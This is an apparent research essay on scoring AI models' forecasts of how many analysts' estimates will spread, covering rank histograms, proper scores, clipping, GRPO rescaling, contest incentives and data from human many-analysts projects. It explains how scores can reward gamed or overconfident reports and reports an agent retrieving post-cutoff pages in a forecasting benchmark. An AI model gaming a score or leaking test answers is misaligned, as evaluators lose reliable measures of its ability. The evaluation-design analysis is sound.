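Only the pooled histogram is evidence of whether the report was honest. In a study with 29 analysts, the middle row means that about 12 estimates fall in the highest fifth and probably none in the lowest. The model would look biased from that study alone, but in the next study the centre may be one unit lower, and the histogram would then slope the other way. Similarly, the dome in the first row doesn't show that the model is underconfident.

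Gneiting and colleagues use the same numbers to show that a flat histogram does not distinguish an informed forecaster from an uninformed one. Their "climatological" forecaster ignores the differences between cases and always reports the distribution with variance 2. Their ideal forecaster knows each centre and reports a distribution with variance 1 around it. Both have flat histograms, but the expected CRPS is 0.798 for the climatological forecaster and 0.564 for the ideal one. With analysts' estimates, the climatological forecaster would be a model that gave every hypothesis the same range, taken from the distribution of estimates in past studies. Its ranges could be calibrated without containing any information specific to the hypothesis. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp, meaning as concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated.

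### How much 29 analysts are worth

The shared centre also limits how much evidence a study contains. In the example, the analysts' errors around the model's centre have a correlation of 0.5. The mean of $k$ equally correlated errors varies as much as the mean of

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation. For 29 analysts this is $29/(1+28\times0.5)$, or 1.9. For 164 analysts it is 1.99, and no number of analysts can bring it above 2. To learn whether a model's ranges tend to lie too high, an evaluator gets about as much from a study with 29 teams as from two unrelated studies with one analyst each.

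The estimates provide more independent information about the spread. Whether an estimate falls in one of the two outer fifths has a correlation of only about 0.13 between analysts, so 29 analysts are equivalent to about six independent outcomes. The number of studies still matters far more than the number of analysts.

Ignoring the correlation leads to false alarms. The usual test for flatness, Pearson's chi-squared test, adds up the squared gaps between actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. With five slots and independent outcomes, the total averages 4 for an honest model, and the test rejects flatness above 9.5. With 29 analysts per study and a correlation of 0.5, an honest model's total averages about 21, so the test would reject flatness more often than not. Adding more studies of the same kind doesn't help, because the average total stays about the same.

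Weather forecasters have the same problem with consecutive days. Bröcker (2018), in *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence*, simulated 100 forecasts that were reliable by construction. Each looked ten steps ahead, so neighbouring forecasts shared most of the events that caused their errors. The standard test gave a p-value of 0.0019, so it would have wrongly rejected the forecasts as unreliable. A corrected test that estimates the correlations from the data gave 0.72. Marzban and colleagues produced a histogram with a pronounced slope from unbiased forecasts, only because successive values were correlated. For real data, they resample whole seasons and show how much each bar varies. For analysts, the evaluator would resample whole studies or use one randomly chosen analyst from each.

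Bröcker's proof also suggests a different design, in which an evaluator reveals the analysts' estimates one at a time and asks the model for a new range after each. The proof shows that the ranks of a reliable forecast are independent if the forecaster knows all earlier outcomes before making each forecast. The 29 ranks would therefore be independent if the model's forecasts were reliable. But only the first rank tests the range the model gave before seeing any estimates, and the later ones increasingly test how well it can estimate the spread within the study.

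### How many slots to draw

When there are few studies, the histogram should also have few slots. Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, asked statisticians to label 432 histograms as uniform or not, and found a rule based on the distance from perfect flatness that agreed with four out of five of their judgments. Heinrich then applied the rule to simulated ranks from perfect forecasts. With 100 independent outcomes, people would wrongly reject about 5% of perfect forecasts if the histogram had five slots, and about a third if it had nine. With 50 outcomes or fewer, the rate of false rejections is often 50% or higher for any useful number of slots. A histogram with two slots would look flatter but could not reveal a wrong spread, because a U shape needs at least three slots.

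By the calculation above, an evaluator would need about 50 studies like the red-card project to get the equivalent of 100 independent outcomes for judging the centres. Combining slots makes a small histogram easier to read but adds no information, so Heinrich advises running formal tests on the original ranks. The simplest way to get even slots is to choose a number of draws that lets the ranks divide equally. For example, 29 draws give 30 ranks, which make five slots of six ranks each.

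### A diagnostic and not a reward

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen write that proper scores are suited to ranking models but can hide information such as the direction of a bias. Over enough studies, a clear slope in the rank histogram shows whether a model tends to place its ranges too high or too low, and a clear U or dome shows a problem with its spread, its centres or the way it makes its list. Separate histograms for different fields can narrow down the cause. A flat histogram means only that the check found no fault. UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, likewise warns in its training material that errors in different weather regimes can average out and make the spread look better than it is.

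Training a model to produce a flat histogram would be a mistake. One could do so with the reliability index, which Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen define as the sum, over all slots, of the absolute difference between the actual and expected share. The index is calculated from a whole set of reports, so the best report on one question depends on the others. If the model's earlier ranges were too high, it could improve the index by making the next one too low. The index also penalises honest reports for chance variation. With 100 independent outcomes and five slots, an honest model has an expected index of about 0.16, while a model that arranged its ranges to fill the slots evenly would get a perfect 0.

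A model can produce a flat histogram without knowing anything about the answers. Suppose it returns five values for every question. On the first question, all five are plus a million. On each later question, one more of them is minus a million, until all five are on the sixth. Every analyst on the first question then falls in the lowest slot, every analyst on the second falls in the next slot, and after six questions each slot holds exactly a sixth of the analysts' estimates. The CRPS would give each of these lists an enormous penalty.

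## How clipping, rescaling and base rates distort the incentive

An evaluator can multiply a proper score by a positive number chosen in advance, or add anything that doesn't depend on the model's report, without changing which report has the best expected score. Turning scores into points, rewards or prizes usually involves other changes, and the honest report may then no longer be the best one.

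### Clipping

Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Investor's Last Exam*, give AI agents 86 equity-research assignments. Some ask for an 80% interval for a figure that the company published only after the agent's information cutoff. The interval earns

$$B\cdot\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\mathrm{IS}}{S}\right),$$

where $B$ is the number of points available, IS is the interval score and $S$ is a scale set for the task. The floor at zero stops one bad miss from cancelling points earned elsewhere.

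Suppose a model assigns equal probability to all outcomes between 0 and 10, and $S$ is 5. The honest interval runs from 1 to 9. Its width of 8 exceeds $S$, so it earns nothing wherever the outcome falls. The interval from 4.5 to 5.5 earns 0.8 of the points in the 10% of cases where it contains the outcome, and a smaller share when it misses by less than 0.4. On average it earns 0.112. Without the floor, the honest interval would do better, because its expected interval score is 9, compared with 21.25 for the narrow one, and lower scores are better.

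The floor makes all large misses equally bad, while the model still pays in full for width. A larger scale reduces the problem:

| Scale $S$ | Credit for the honest interval | Width of the best interval | Outcomes it contains | Its credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2.2 | 22% | 0.139 |
| 10 | 0.164 | 4.4 | 44% | 0.278 |
| 14 | 0.369 | 6.2 | 62% | 0.389 |
| 18 | 0.500 | 8.0 | 80% | 0.500 |

In this example, honesty pays only if $S$ is at least 18, which is the worst score the honest interval can get.

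The clipped rule improved on the original rubric. In a task about the revenue of Amazon's cloud business, that rubric gave separate credit for a narrow interval, and one model earned 15.8 points out of 100 for an interval that missed. Under the clipped rule, a miss of that size earns nothing. But the scale for this task is $5,068 million, or 12% of the actual revenue, so any interval wider than that also earns nothing, even if it is centred on the actual revenue. A model with normally distributed beliefs should report an interval at least that wide once its standard deviation reaches about 4.7% of revenue. That much doubt is realistic, because the revised point forecast from GPT-6 Astra, the benchmark's top scorer, was off by 4.1%.

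Using many analysts offers some protection, provided the evaluator averages the interval score over them before applying the floor. If a very large number of estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and $S=10$, the honest interval then gets 0.1 and the narrow one gets 0. Averaging doesn't help with uncertainty about the ensemble's centre, because all the estimates can fall outside the interval at once.

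Limiting the outcomes is safer than limiting the score. The evaluator fixes a range in advance and moves any estimate or interval endpoint outside it to the nearer end. The honest endpoints remain the best because moving the values doesn't change their order. The score for an 80% interval can then never exceed ten times the length of the range, so this maximum can serve as $S$ and the floor never applies. In the example, the honest interval earns 0.91 and the narrow one 0.79. The drawback is that all credits lie closer together.

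For a full distribution, *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes a weighted CRPS that can do the same job by adding up the squared gaps only over a chosen range. It is proper, but it gives the same score to two reports that differ only outside that range. A third repair keeps the clipped credit but has the evaluator pick the interval. The model reports a distribution, and the evaluator scores the interval that would earn the most if that distribution were right. *A new example for a proper scoring rule* (Barczy, 2019) cites a theorem by Brehmer and Gneiting that this kind of step makes an improper score proper under a regularity condition.

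### Putting studies on one scale

One study may report odds ratios and another dollars, so we can't simply average their scores. Even when the units agree, an average CRPS gives more weight to cases with larger uncertainty, as *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) explains. If a model's range is 50% too wide in two studies, one with a spread of 1 and the other with a spread of 10, the penalty is ten times as large in the second.

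Dividing each score by the standard deviation of the analysts' estimates can distort the incentive, because nobody knows this number when the model makes its report. Lerch and colleagues give the general rule that if an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome, the best report is a density proportional to $w(y)g(y)$ instead of the true density $g(y)$.

The same calculation works for whole ensembles. Suppose the model thinks the analysts' spread is equally likely to be 1 or 10. Dividing by the realised spread gives these cases weights of 1 and 1/10, so the best report assigns the tight case a probability of

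$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot 1}{\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{10}}=\frac{10}{11}.$$

If the estimates are normal around a known centre, the honest 80% interval extends 8.4 on either side. The interval that scores best after the division extends only 1.5 on either side and contains, on average, 49% of the estimates.

A smaller distortion remains even if the model estimates the true spread correctly, because ensembles whose estimates happen to fall close together get more weight in the score. For $k$ independent normal estimates, the report that scores best on average has a variance of $(k-1)/k$ times the true variance, which is 20% too small with five analysts and 3% too small with 29.

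Selecting studies by their results also weights them by outcome, but it can reward ranges that are too wide. If an evaluator tests models only on projects made famous by the analysts' disagreement, the report that scores best is wider than it should be. Lerch and colleagues simulate a similar mistake with a forecaster whose forecasts are always 2.5 units too high. Over all cases, its average CRPS is 2.05, compared with 0.46 for a perfectly informed forecaster. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the biased forecaster appears better, at 0.79 against 0.96. Evaluators should therefore choose studies by features known before the analysts report.

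A scale fixed in advance avoids these problems. It could be the typical spread in earlier studies from the same field, or the standard error from one default specification that the evaluator runs before recruiting analysts. A poorly chosen scale gives some studies too much weight in the average, but the model still does best by reporting honestly in every study.

Positive quantities can also be put on a logarithmic scale. Qin and Andriushchenko point out that the interval score remains proper because the logarithm preserves order and they apply it to both the interval and the answer. This removes the units but not the differences in difficulty. In their benchmark, most models' intervals contained more than 80% of the answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. The logarithm also can't be used for effects that can be zero or negative, including many regression coefficients.

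*Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) describes an alternative by Bolin and Wallin that works for either sign, the scaled CRPS. With lower scores better, it is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|X-y|}{\mathbb{E}|X-X'|}+\tfrac12\log \mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the report. The first term divides the error by the model's own spread, and the second charges for that spread, so the model gains nothing by inflating it. Changing the units adds the same constant to every model's score. One drawback is that a report with no spread at all gets an infinite penalty unless it is exactly right, in which case the score is undefined.

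### Rescaling inside the training algorithm

Even if the evaluator's score is proper, the training method may rescale it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models, samples several replies to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

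The subtraction is harmless, but dividing by the standard deviation distorts the incentive. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and all the replies are close to 80%. Under the logarithmic score, small differences between the replies change the score four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference, so the cases where the event doesn't happen count for only a quarter of what they should. In large groups, training then pushes the replies toward odds of 16 to 1 (94%) instead of 4 to 1 (80%). Once the replies reach 94%, the target moves to 98.5%. The four-to-one ratio is the same for every smooth proper score, so switching to the Brier score wouldn't help.

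*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that rescaling rewards can make a model overconfident. In a simulation with known probabilities, a small model trained with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of rewards, ended up giving the lowest or highest probability available to it, 1% or 99%. The paper also reports training a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect in a cell. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was 67% with the division and 68% without it, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

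*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for questions with more than two answers, GRPO weights each possible outcome in inverse proportion to the spread of the replies' scores under that outcome (plus a small constant). This can make forecasts too sharp, too flat or shifted. In the paper's experiments on real events, forecasts became too sharp. Subtracting the mean score without dividing by the spread leaves the expected direction of training unchanged.

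The same thing can happen with ranges for analysts' estimates. In the earlier example with an uncertain centre, the honest report has a standard deviation of 1.41. With very many analysts, making it slightly narrower improves the CRPS a little in 65% of studies and worsens it by a larger amount in the other 35%. The division removes this difference in size, so if a model's replies differed only slightly, and only in width, training would settle at a standard deviation of about 1.22.

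*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) notes that the division also gives extra weight to questions on which all replies earn similar rewards, which does harm when the small differences between those rewards are mostly noise. With few analysts per study, the differences would often be mostly noise.

### Prizes for the top score

A forecaster who wants the best score in a contest has a different aim from one who wants a good score on average. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which raises her estimated chance of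 winning to 80%.

The winner of a 2017 competition to predict American college basketball results said he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, and then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

Reported ranges have the same weakness. In the uncertain-centre example, a report with a standard deviation of 1.3 has a slightly worse expected CRPS than the honest report of 1.41, yet it beats the honest report in about 61% of studies. Selection alone can therefore favour ranges that are too narrow, because a developer who trains many versions and keeps the one that scored best on one or two studies will tend to keep a version with such ranges.

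More questions help, but slowly. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves a lower bound on the number of events any competition needs to reliably pick a nearly best forecaster, and this bound quadruples when the tolerated gap in accuracy halves. Larger contests don't necessarily restore honesty either. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) finds that forecasters consistently exaggerate in some larger contests and report nearly truthfully in others.

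Witkowski and colleagues' remedy is a lottery. Let $R_i$ be entrant $i$'s proper score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 with higher scores better. With $n$ entrants, entrant $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac1n+\frac1n\left(R_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j\right).$$

The probabilities add up to 1, and each entrant's chance of winning rises in proportion to its own score, so entrants again do best by reporting honestly. In the example above, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she says 80% and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%. Subtracting the other entrants' scores preserves this incentive, but dividing by the sum of all scores would destroy it, for the same reason as in GRPO.

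The lottery hardly favours the better forecaster, and with $n$ entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$. A second version holds one lottery per event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. Its chance of picking the best forecaster approaches one as the number of independent events grows, but many-analysts studies are too rare for this to help much. An evaluator who doesn't need a single winner can avoid the problem by publishing every model's average score with its margin of error.

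### Honest reports that show little judgment

Like the climatological forecaster described earlier, a model that gives every economics question the same typical range can be honest and have a flat rank histogram without showing any judgment about individual questions.

Comparing the model with a fixed base-rate forecast reveals this. The evaluator builds one distribution from past studies in the field, uses it for every new study, and computes

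$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{model's average score}}{\text{base rate's average score}}.$$

A model that repeats the base rate has a skill of zero. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, where a third of the variance is predictable, the base-rate forecast has an average CRPS of 0.57 and the fully informed forecast 0.46, so perfect use of the available information gives a skill of only about 19%. This skill ratio is suitable for describing results but not for training, because computing it for each study and then averaging would again divide by something that depends on the outcome. The difference between the two scores is safe to train on.

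A model's skill score depends on the baseline. Ye and colleagues use a forecast that gives every answer the same probability. On one benchmark, that forecast had a Brier score of 0.771, the untrained model 0.731 and the trained model 0.626. This gives the trained model a skill of 19%, yet it still did clearly worse than the crowd's forecasts. Similarly, a model that uses only the fact that psychologists' estimates vary more than economists' would show skill against a base rate that pools both fields. The baseline should therefore use whatever a simple lookup could provide, such as the field and the type of data.

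A model can also gain skill without getting better at predicting how much the analysts disagree. In the uncertain-centre example, learning each study's centre would be enough to give a model a skill of 29%. Scoring the analysts' differences from their mean, as described earlier, isolates the part of the task that concerns analytic variation.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) uses a more tangible baseline, an estimate based on five real data points. Language models gave distributions for 178 statistics, such as average salaries in a certain group of jobs, and the paper compared each model's CRPS (lower is better) with the baseline's. The best model's CRPS was about equal to the baseline's for company funding, 1.17 times as high for health statistics and 2.42 times as high for salaries. We can similarly compare a model's range with a list of analysts' estimates. If the estimates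 in a study are normal with standard deviation 1, using $m$ of them to predict the others gives an expected CRPS of $0.564\,(1+1/m)$. The honest report in the uncertain-centre example scores 0.798, so it predicts better than a list of two estimates but worse than a list of three.

### Ensembles the model has already read

A skill score measured against a base rate doesn't distinguish prediction from recall. A model that remembers the 29 estimates from the red-card study would appear exceptionally skilled, so the test needs unpublished studies.

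A date limit is a partial substitute. Ye and colleagues trained only on events from after their base model's release, so the model couldn't have memorised the outcomes. But a model with internet access can look them up. When Jiang and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra search the public web, 57% of its runs contained sources from after the cutoff. In one run, the agent restricted its search to pages from before 24 March 2026 but still retrieved a page from July with the Tesla delivery figures it was supposed to forecast. The model's overall score was 68.3 with web search and 68.1 with a properly frozen database, so the leak couldn't be detected from the score.

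Evaluators therefore need to keep the analysts' estimates offline until the model has reported its range. They should also keep that range from the analysts, because it could influence their estimates, which is a particular concern if the analysts are AI systems. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that when a forecast can influence its own outcome, no score except a constant one is proper in general.

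Commissioning a new many-analysts study for every test would be expensive. Renda and colleagues avoided a similar cost by computing new statistics from existing datasets, such as the average weight of adults with a random combination of medical conditions. An evaluator could similarly rerun archived analysis code on a subset of the data that no team had analysed separately, such as a single football league. The estimates would be new, but if their spread is close to the published spread, a model could still score well from memory. Renda and colleagues kept a statistic only if it differed enough from the figure for the whole dataset, and the same filter would make sense here.

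Testing a model on unpublished studies doesn't reveal whether it is just repeating its field's typical spread, since that works equally well on new questions. It also doesn't rule out partial recall, because earlier papers may have tested the same hypothesis on other data. Those papers would help the model predict the centre of the estimates, but would help less with their spread. Each unpublished study also stops being useful once its results are published or a developer has used its scores to choose between models.

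## What studies of human analysts show about the target

The worked examples so far mostly drew the analysts' estimates from a normal distribution. Projects with human analysts show what the estimates look like in practice and how much their spread depends on how the organisers ran the project.

### Four large projects

Menkveld and colleagues gave 164 teams of finance researchers 720 million records of trades in EuroStoxx 50 futures, which are contracts on an index of large European companies. The teams tested six hypotheses about trends between 2002 and 2018, such as whether the market had become more efficient, and reported each trend as an average percentage change per year.

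*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues, 2025) asked 146 teams how a US immigration policy, Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, affected the probability that the people it covered worked full-time. Every team used data from the same public survey and did the task three times, under increasingly strict instructions.

*Same data, different analysts*, by Gould and colleagues, describes the ecology project, in which 174 teams analyzed two unpublished datasets. One was used to study how competition with siblings affects the growth of young blue tits, and the other how grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. The blue tit effects ranged almost continuously from strongly negative to about zero, and some were significantly positive. Most of the eucalyptus effects were close to zero, but several were far from it.

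These three projects had many analysts and few questions. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026) covered many questions with few analysts on each. At least five analysts retested one claim from each of 100 published studies on the original data, for a total of 504 reanalyses.

| Project | Analysts | Questions | Spread of the estimates |
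|---|---|---|---|
| Menkveld and colleagues | 164 teams | 6 | Interquartile range from 0.8 to 21.4 percentage points |
| Huntington-Klein and colleagues | 146 teams | 1, asked three times | Interquartile range of 3.1 percentage points the first time |
| Gould and colleagues | 174 teams | 2 | Effects of both signs on both questions |
| Aczel and colleagues | 457 people | 100 | 34% of estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of the original |

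Some of this spread is sampling error, which would shrink with larger datasets. Teams that treat the same data differently, for example by using daily or yearly averages, pick up different chance fluctuations. Menkveld and colleagues resampled the trading data 1,000 times and repeated the teams' typical analyses on each sample. For market efficiency, the test statistics from different analyses had an average correlation of only 0.03. The median standard error was 2.5 points, so if the errors were independent and normal, sampling error alone would produce an interquartile range of 3.4. The actual interquartile range was 6.7, so on the same assumptions sampling error accounts for about a quarter of the variance. The rest reflects differences between the methods that more data would not remove, and Menkveld and colleagues rejected the hypothesis of no such differences for all six trends.

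### Extreme estimates

The finance estimates are nowhere near normal. The table gives the teams' first results, before any feedback, in percentage points per year.

| Trend | Median | Interquartile range | Range from 10% to 90% quantile | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | 6.7 | 27.3 | 5,818 |
| Trading costs | 0.0 | 7.5 | 28.4 | 14,537 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | −3.3 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 9.4 |
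| Clients' trading costs | 0.1 | 5.9 | 27.1 | 490,024 |
| Market orders' share of client orders | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 38 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0 | 21.4 | 248.5 | 729 |

For a normal distribution, the range from the 10% to the 90% quantile is 1.9 times the interquartile range. Here it is 3 to 12 times the interquartile range, so the tails are heavy even without the most extreme tenth of teams at each end.

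The standard deviations depend almost entirely on a few teams. One team reported that clients' trading costs had changed by −6,275,383% a year, while all the other teams' estimates were between −2,897% and 870%. Without that team, the standard deviation falls from 490,024 to 245.

Such an estimate also ruins a comparison based on the raw CRPS. Suppose a model's report matches the other 163 estimates exactly but omits this one. The two cumulative distributions then differ by 1/164 over a stretch of more than six million points, and the integrated quadratic distance is about 233. A report that includes the outlier but places all 164 estimates 200 points too high has a distance of at most 200, so it gets the better score. The score would depend mostly on whether the model happened to guess one team's extreme estimate.

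The evaluator can solve this by limiting the outcomes to a range fixed in advance, as suggested earlier for intervals. If every estimate below −100% counts as −100% and every estimate above 100% counts as 100%, leaving out the outlier worsens the score by only about 0.004.

A model could predict some of the extreme estimates, because they come from averaging relative changes. Suppose a quantity alternates between 1 and 2 each day. It has no trend, but its daily changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25%. Multiplying by 250 trading days gives an annual "trend" of 6,250%. In the finance project, 60% of teams averaged relative changes, and 37% worked with daily data. When Menkveld and colleagues reran the market-efficiency analysis with relative changes, the median trend was −4.56% a year with yearly data, −200% with monthly data and −23,000% with daily data. Fitting a straight line or averaging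 changes in logarithms avoided the problem.

Menkveld and colleagues' view that no analysis is right in an absolute sense is hard to accept for a decline of 23,000% a year, since a quantity that can't go below zero can't fall by more than 100%. An analyst ensemble can therefore include results that nobody would defend after a second look. An evaluator should tell the model whether to forecast what analysts will report or what they could defend, because the two forecasts would have very different tails.

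### Whether the teams estimated the same quantity

Clients' trading revenue had the largest interquartile range in the finance project, and much of the spread came from teams disagreeing about which sign to give a change. The revenue could be negative, and when it became more negative, 79% of teams called this a negative change and 21% a positive one. Two teams could therefore report opposite signs while agreeing completely about what had happened to clients. In the reruns, no other decision affected the estimates for this trend as much.

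The market-efficiency question allowed a more substantial difference. Prices in an efficient market should move like a random walk, and a team can check this over seconds or over months. Nearly all the reruns that compared short periods, such as seconds with minutes, showed a decline in efficiency, while about half of those that compared days with months showed an increase. These teams measured different properties of the market, both of which fit the term "market efficiency".

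The ecologists left even more open. The teams had to decide for themselves which variable represented a nestling's growth, and the data included both body mass and leg length. Gould and colleagues therefore converted each result to a correlation, using the test statistic $t$ and its degrees of freedom:

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{t^2}{t^2+\mathit{df}}}.$$

The conversion puts all results on one scale but doesn't make them answers to the same question. It also loses some results, mostly because submissions lacked necessary information, which left the project with 141 usable effects for the birds and 85 for the seedlings. These 226 effects outnumber the teams, so some teams must have contributed more than one. A scorer who wants to know what share of analysts will find a given effect should give each team the same total weight.

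Auspurg and Brüderl, in their reanalysis of the soccer project, raised the general objection that analysts may disagree because the organisers stated the research question imprecisely. If so, the spread of estimates is a poor measure of how uncertain the answer to any one precise question is.

Menkveld and colleagues reply that one of their hypotheses was very precise. The data labelled each side of every trade as a client's or as the exchange member's own, so calculating the clients' share of volume should have been straightforward. The middle half of the teams still reported trends in that share from −3.5% to −2.4% a year, and a tenth of the teams reported −0.1% or higher. In the reruns, how a team calculated the trend mattered most, and whether it counted contracts or euros made almost no difference.

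This reply shows that a clear question doesn't remove the spread, but the same data also support the objection, because the two hypotheses about shares had interquartile ranges of 1.2 and 0.8 points, while the other four had ranges of 5.9 or more.

Huntington-Klein and colleagues designed an experiment partly to test the objection. In the first round, teams could estimate the policy's effect however they liked. In the second, the organisers specified which people the policy had affected and which people to compare them with, and told the teams to compare how the two groups had changed. In the third, the teams also received data the organisers had cleaned.

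| Round | Interquartile range of the effects | Interquartile range of the sample sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice of method | 3.1 points | 295,187 |
| Fixed comparison groups | 4.0 points | 29,144 |
| Fixed groups and cleaned data | 2.4 points | about 0 |

Making the question precise did not bring the estimates closer together. Huntington-Klein and colleagues attribute the wider spread in the second round largely to teams that did not fully follow the instructions. The teams' sample sizes differed, which supports this explanation, because teams that followed the instructions exactly should have ended up with the same people. In the third round, the interquartile range was still 77% of its original size, and the reduction in variance was not statistically significant.

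This is the best available evidence against the idea that unclear questions explain most of the disagreement, but it concerns only one question, and the middle half of the teams were fairly close together from the start. Clearer wording would probably have reduced disagreement more in the finance project, where different readings of a question could reverse the sign of an answer.

Aczel and colleagues could not test the role of ambiguity in a controlled way, but they excluded studies whose claims they could not link to a single statistical result. When the original paper had several results for one claim, they gave the analysts instructions, such as which data to exclude. Even so, two thirds of the new estimates differed from the original by more than 0.05 standard deviations.

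A proper score remains proper when the question is ambiguous, because the model can report the mixture of answers it expects from analysts who interpret the question differently. But the score then partly measures how well the model predicts those interpretations. To test judgment about data and methods, the evaluator should specify the quantity to be estimated and give the model the same instructions as the analysts.

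### Predicting the spread without predicting the teams

The finance project suggests that a model does not need a detailed account of each analyst's decisions to forecast their estimates. Menkveld and colleagues asked every team to describe its method as a series of six to nine multiple-choice decisions, then ran the resulting analyses themselves. The results were about as widely spread as the teams' actual estimates, but they poorly predicted what any particular team had reported.

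Other projects have also had little success in explaining individual results. In ecology, teams with an unusual set of variables were no more likely to report effects far from the average. Huntington-Klein and colleagues found no effect of researchers' background or experience. They cite a many-analysts study by Breznau and colleagues in which such characteristics explained only a small share of the variation.

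This helps with scoring a reported range, because the CRPS compares the range with the distribution of the estimates, regardless of which team produced each one. A model could get a realistic spread by simulating the analyses, using the common options and the approximate share of analysts who choose each. For the finance reruns, Menkveld and colleagues had these shares from the questionnaire, but a model would have to estimate them.

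### Who took part, and what they were told

The organisers of these projects tried to remove the reasons a scientist may have in ordinary research to prefer a significant result. Everyone who completed all stages of the finance project became a co-author whatever they found, and only four of the original 168 teams dropped out. The organisers also told teams to work in complete secrecy. Huntington-Klein and colleagues asked researchers to treat the analysis as their own idea and not to try to match or differ from other teams' results.

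The reanalysts of published studies were less independent. Aczel and colleagues gave them the original papers, because removing the description of the methods could also have removed information they needed to understand the claim. Seeing the papers may have drawn their choices towards the original analysis, though some may have wanted to find something new. The analysts chose which studies to work on and received $100 for each reanalysis. Of the 1,141 people who volunteered, 459 submitted work on time.

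The published estimates in this project tend to be larger than the reanalyses of the same data. Excluding effects larger than 5 standard deviations, the mean was 0.73 for the original estimates and 0.49 for the reanalyses, and the medians were 0.43 and 0.35. Aczel and colleagues say that the original authors may have leaned towards larger effects, the reanalysts towards smaller ones, or both. The selection of claims probably contributed too, because the project included only claims that the original authors had supported with a statistically significant result. Analyses of the same dataset that give larger effects are more likely to reach significance.

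Because of this difference, a language model that has learned from the published literature how large effects usually are would tend to centre its ranges above the estimates of independent analysts who have no stake in the result. The rank histogram would then slope down to the right.

The projects disagree about whether quality matters when choosing which analysts to include in the target. In the finance project, the interquartile range was a third smaller when peer evaluators' ratings were one standard deviation higher, and a quarter smaller when a team's results were one standard deviation more reproducible from its code. Better-qualified teams had a slightly larger interquartile range but produced fewer extreme estimates. In ecology, at least four reviewers rated each analysis without seeing its results, and Gould and colleagues found no strong relationship between the ratings and how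 far an estimate lay from the average. Aczel and colleagues saw no pattern by self-rated statistical expertise, though most of their analysts rated themselves highly. Dropping low-rated analyses would change the target, and only the finance data clearly support doing so.

### What feedback did to the spread

After submitting their first results, the finance teams went through three rounds of revision. They received comments from two anonymous evaluators, then read the five highest-rated papers, and finally gave whatever estimate they now believed, even if their own code had not produced it. The table shows Menkveld and colleagues' estimates of the average spread over the six hypotheses.

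| Stage | Interquartile range | Range from 10% to 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| First results | 7.2 | 56.3 |
| After comments | 6.2 | 33.3 |
| After reading the five best papers | 4.5 | 21.2 |
| Final estimates | 3.8 | 17.9 |

The interquartile range fell by 47% in total, a significant reduction, though most of the individual steps were too uncertain to be significant on their own. The number of extreme estimates fell fastest, as one would expect if reviewers pointed out obvious mistakes.

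All the teams received feedback, so the effect of feedback can't be separated from the effect of having more time. Huntington-Klein and colleagues randomly assigned two thirds of their researchers to review one another in pairs, used the rest as a comparison group, and found no effect on the estimates. However, revision was optional, and most researchers didn't revise. Each researcher in a pair also saw only one other analysis, whereas the finance teams all read the same five papers.

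The third and fourth stages make the estimates less informative about what analysts would conclude independently. If a dozen teams adopt the method of one highly rated paper, they agree because they read the same paper. Its method may well be better, but the teams' agreement does not amount to a dozen independent confirmations.

An evaluator therefore has to tell the model which stage's estimates it will be scored against. Suppose the estimates at each stage were normally distributed around the same known centre. If the evaluator used the final estimates, a range with the right width for the first stage would get a CRPS about 14% worse than a range with the right width for the final stage. If the evaluator used the first estimates, the range suited to the final stage would do about 7% worse than the one suited to the first. Either penalty could decide a ranking for reasons unrelated to the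 model's judgment.

### Researchers' forecasts of one another

The finance project also gave its teams the closest human equivalent of the model's task. For each of the six hypotheses, Menkveld and colleagues asked every team to predict the standard deviation of all the teams' first estimates. They then chose 20% of the teams at random, drew one prediction from each, and paid the team $300 if that prediction was within 50% of the actual standard deviation.

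On average, the predictions were 71.7% below the actual values. The teams underestimated the spread significantly for five of the six hypotheses. For clients' share of trading volume, the most clearly defined quantity, the average prediction was only 9% too low, a gap that could be due to chance.

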